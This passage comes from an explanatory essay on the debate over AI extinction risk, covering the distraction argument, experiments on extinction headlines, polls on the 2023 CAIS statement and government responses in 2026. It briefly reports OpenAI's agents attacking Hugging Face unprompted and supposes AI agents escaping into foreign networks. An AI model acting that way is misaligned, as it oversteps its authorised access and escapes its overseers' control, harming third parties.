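Richards and his co-authors developed the distraction argument more fully than most. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, funders have limited money, and people take cues from each other about what to notice, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. Richards's group thinks that making extinction a global priority would draw attention away from surveillance, biased decision-making and the effects of AI on workers, while work on those problems would not make extinction more likely. For example, a rule against releasing AI models openly might stop a dangerous system from spreading but could also make it harder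 to examine models or prevent monopolies.

Some critics compare the case for concern to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every ordinary problem. They also mention asteroids, which could destroy humanity but get relatively little money because a strike is so improbable.

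This is a good objection to arguments that rely on infinite stakes, but most worried researchers do not need such arguments. A 5% chance of extinction is alarming even if the stakes are finite, and it is far higher than any sensible estimate of the chance of a fatal asteroid this century. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, defends the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. So the disagreement is mainly about the probability. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and their priorities are reasonable on that assumption.

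They also suggest why so many researchers carry on as normal. They argue that someone who truly accepted the wager would want to stop all AI research, or at least have governments control it as they do nuclear weapons. They suspect that most researchers want neither, and infer that researchers consider extinction a remote possibility. The ESPAI does not support this inference, since half of its respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. A researcher can accept that estimate and still oppose nuclear-style control, because it might not work, might give governments too much power, or might deprive the world of new medicines.

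#### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, recruited 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

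The extinction headlines worked, in the sense that they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
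|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | +0.18 (five-point scale) | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | +0.12 (five-point scale) | No |
| How much they would matter | 2 | −0.42 (ten-point scale) | Borderline |
| How much they would matter | 3 | +0.11 (ten-point scale) | No |
| How likely they are | 2 | +0.36 (ten-point scale) | No |
| How likely they are | 3 | +0.07 (ten-point scale) | No |

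The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The one fall, in Study 2, may be a sign of distraction, but it did not recur in the larger Study 3. By a rough calculation from the published figures, Study 3's results make a fall of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely. The paper's title states that there is no distraction, which is slightly more confident than the results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report no *consistent* evidence of it.

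The experiments also give a little support to the view that the warnings work as advertising. People who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of doing harm, including, in Study 1, ordinary harm, though that doesn't mean they wanted to buy it.

Strangely, participants rated the impact existential risks would have if they happened about the same as the impact of immediate harms. Anyone who seriously imagined everybody dying would presumably rate that as worse than misinformation, so many participants may not have taken the scenarios literally.

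*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". People who rate problems on separate scales can give them all high scores, but legislators have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and political agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

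There is less evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues found that attention to immediate harms held steady or grew while people were discussing extinction, but it might have grown faster without that discussion. In Britain, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also includes a complaint from poorer countries that rich countries worried about future suffering may overlook people who are suffering now, and it notes that misinformation had already done damage in Kenya before chatbots existed.

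### Experts in the wrong subject

Some critics accept that the researchers who warn about AI are honest and clever, but doubt that they have the relevant expertise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to unfold, because companies and governments are slow to reorganise around new tools. If they are right, economic historians may be better than AI researchers at predicting its effects over the next thirty years.

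In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) traces two well-known predictions from that year, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to a chain of three claims: AI will rapidly improve its own intelligence, this will produce a superintelligence, and the superintelligence will have lethal goals. The predictions depend on all three being true. He published in November 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026, but those incidents would have done little to settle whether the claims are true. OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone asking them to, which is relevant to the third claim, but they were not superintelligent and killed no one.

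Yampolskiy makes the same complaint about the sceptics, since most AI researchers do not specialise in safety. He adds that they have a conflict of interest, and compares the industry's reassurances to those of tobacco companies. But if only safety researchers count as experts, nearly all the experts will have chosen a career based on the danger they are judging.

He also defines "AI risk denial" so broadly that it includes people who accept the danger but do not act on it. By that standard, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and keeps working on speech recognition is in denial. Some such researchers may be, but others have looked at the available organisations, or at their own skills, and decided that they would not help much.

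Mitchell thinks the surveys leave out a different group, AI ethics specialists. She told Scientific American that the 2023 ESPAI still did not cover the main AI ethics conferences. People who study how AI harms particular groups may well give extinction a lower priority. Including them could therefore change the results, though the ESPAI's sample is so large that a few hundred more people would not move its median far.

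Anyone who wants to know who is right in this dispute has to look at the arguments, because people with nearly identical expertise disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research. In September 2026, after the incidents, the French outlet Alliancy reported that LeCun still believed language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

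If people judge a warning by its source, the same words should persuade them more when they come from Hinton than from the head of a company that sells AI. Researchers could easily test this by showing everyone the same paragraph and varying only the name underneath, the number of signatories or the speaker's employer. No such experiment on extinction warnings seems to have been published.

The closest studies vary too many things at once. *Paper Summary*, a write-up of research on American and Dutch adults, describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, saw one news item or video, and estimated it again. The items included a video of Musk, a CNN report on Hawking, and articles from Vox and Salon. Some participants raised their estimates, and the researchers counted each of them as more aware of the risk. But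 the items differed in length, format and argument as well as speaker. People asked to guess a percentage twice will also sometimes guess higher the second time by chance, so counting every rise overstates the effect.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. People responded more to harms close to their own lives, such as job loss or damage to relationships and mental health. The team also found little evidence that warnings from authority figures had increased public interest in AI. Because the team wants to mobilise the public, it was looking for messages that motivate people, and a true message may fail to do that.

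In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' perceptions of AI science and scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI had become more common in everyday life. Those perceptions were less partisan than perceptions of climate science.

### The extinction statement in opinion polls

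Pollsters have often asked members of the public about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities did so within days of the statement's publication, and the AI Policy Institute followed in July. That October, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, published by the British government, used almost the same wording in nine countries. Public First's *AI Safety* reports another British poll from around that time. Harvard students surveyed their fellow undergraduates in April 2024 for the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), and Kestin and Soares questioned the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026.

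| Poll | Date | People asked | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | 2,407 U.S. adults | 59% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 U.S. voters | 70% | Not reported |
| Public First | 2023 | British public | 48% | 12% |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | October 2023 | About 1,100 adults in each of nine countries | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) | At most 13% |
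| Hirabayashi and colleagues | April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% | Not reported |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 people at a talk | 93% before, 96% after | Not reported |

The table does not show how opinion changed over time. Its two Harvard figures, 40% and 93%, are two years apart but come from very different groups. The 40% comes from undergraduates answering a general survey about AI and their studies. The 93% comes from a 2026 event where only four of the 89 people were undergraduates and about half worked outside universities. All of them had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

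Even polls of similar groups are hard to compare. The two American polls, taken about six weeks apart, differed by 11 points. The first estimated the views of all adults and the second questioned voters, and small changes in recruitment or answer choices can easily produce a gap of that size. The share of people who choose a middle option also varies. In Germany only 40% agreed, but no more than 13% disagreed, so about half did neither.

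#### An evening at Harvard

The 2026 event is more useful as a before-and-after study. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after.

Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question was similar to the ESPAI's, but it asked people to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the answers. Agreement with the extinction statement was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 96% with a net gain of two people. About eleven more people agreed strongly, raising that share from 73% to 85%.

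The people who knew only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Like Gates's interviews, this suggests that a long conversation can change minds when a short text does not. But there was no comparison group, the speaker helped to write the paper, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a persuasive speaker they have just heard.

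#### Agreement without much worry

Many members of the public endorse the statement, but few put AI near the top of their concerns. AI Impacts reports that less than 1% of Americans consider AI the most important political issue. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 68% worried "only a little bit" or less about AI's effects on their daily lives. At Harvard, about 40% of undergraduates agreed with the statement, but only nine of the 134 concerns they described in their own words were about extinction, compared with 44 about jobs. The UCL survey found the same pattern among AI researchers.

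The public's estimates also vary between surveys. In the June 2023 poll, the median American gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 15% chance, higher than the median AI researcher's estimate. But in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that offered answers in words instead of numbers, 66% called extinction "not at all likely".

People who disagree with the statement don't always deny the danger. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 31% of respondents disagreed and explained why. Of these, 36% said other problems were more important, often climate change, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Only 23%, or about 7% of all respondents, denied that AI would cause extinction. Several people objected mainly to the comparison with nuclear war. Those who said AI was not a threat yet seldom explained why a future danger needs no preparation now, a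 question GiveWell had examined at length.

Safety organisations may have more public support than the warnings about extinction. In the nine-country survey, between 59% and 76% of people in each country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Even the lowest of these figures was higher than the share in any country who agreed with the warning about extinction. A body like METR or the UK AI Security Institute can therefore draw support from many people who would not endorse the 2023 statement. Undergraduates who had taken a class on AI were more likely than others to agree with the statement, which fits Field's theory that familiarity increases concern, though concerned students may have been more likely to take the class.

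### Governments in 2026

Donald Trump rejected the request to slow down, which Amodei made in an essay on 12 September 2026. Two days later, Axios reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By the end of the month, Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

On the same day as that vow, 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The administration probably doesn't see superintelligence as only a sales pitch, since it named an accord after it. But the accord leaves the companies to manage the danger, and in 2023 most voters said they did not trust technology executives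 to do that.

The accord does not fit well with the theory that the warnings are a plot to capture regulation. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, Reuters reported, but the agreement reached three weeks later was voluntary and put no burden on smaller competitors. If the companies were using fear to obtain protective laws from Washington, they had not yet succeeded.

The United States and China also agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the *Express Tribune*, so the two governments may have had different dangers in mind. They need little agreement about extinction to set up a channel for reporting accidents, because each would want to know quickly if the other's AI agents had escaped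 into its networks.

Public opinion did not put strong pressure on either government to slow down. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, found that people generally want regulation to put safety before innovation, but that this preference was weakest in China and India. Across the whole sample, elites, who negotiate treaties and advise presidents, were less likely than other citizens to put safety first.

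Officials could investigate the summer's incidents without first deciding whether Hinton or LeCun was right. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the leading AI companies, but Axios reported that its investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

There is less evidence that the incidents changed whom people believed. Trump still refused to slow AI down, LeCun had not changed his mind about language models, and Amodei, who became more alarmed, had been warning about AI for a decade. The effect on the public is unknown. No pollster seems to have repeated the 2023 question with a representative sample since the summer, though YouGov could ask another thousand American voters in a few days.
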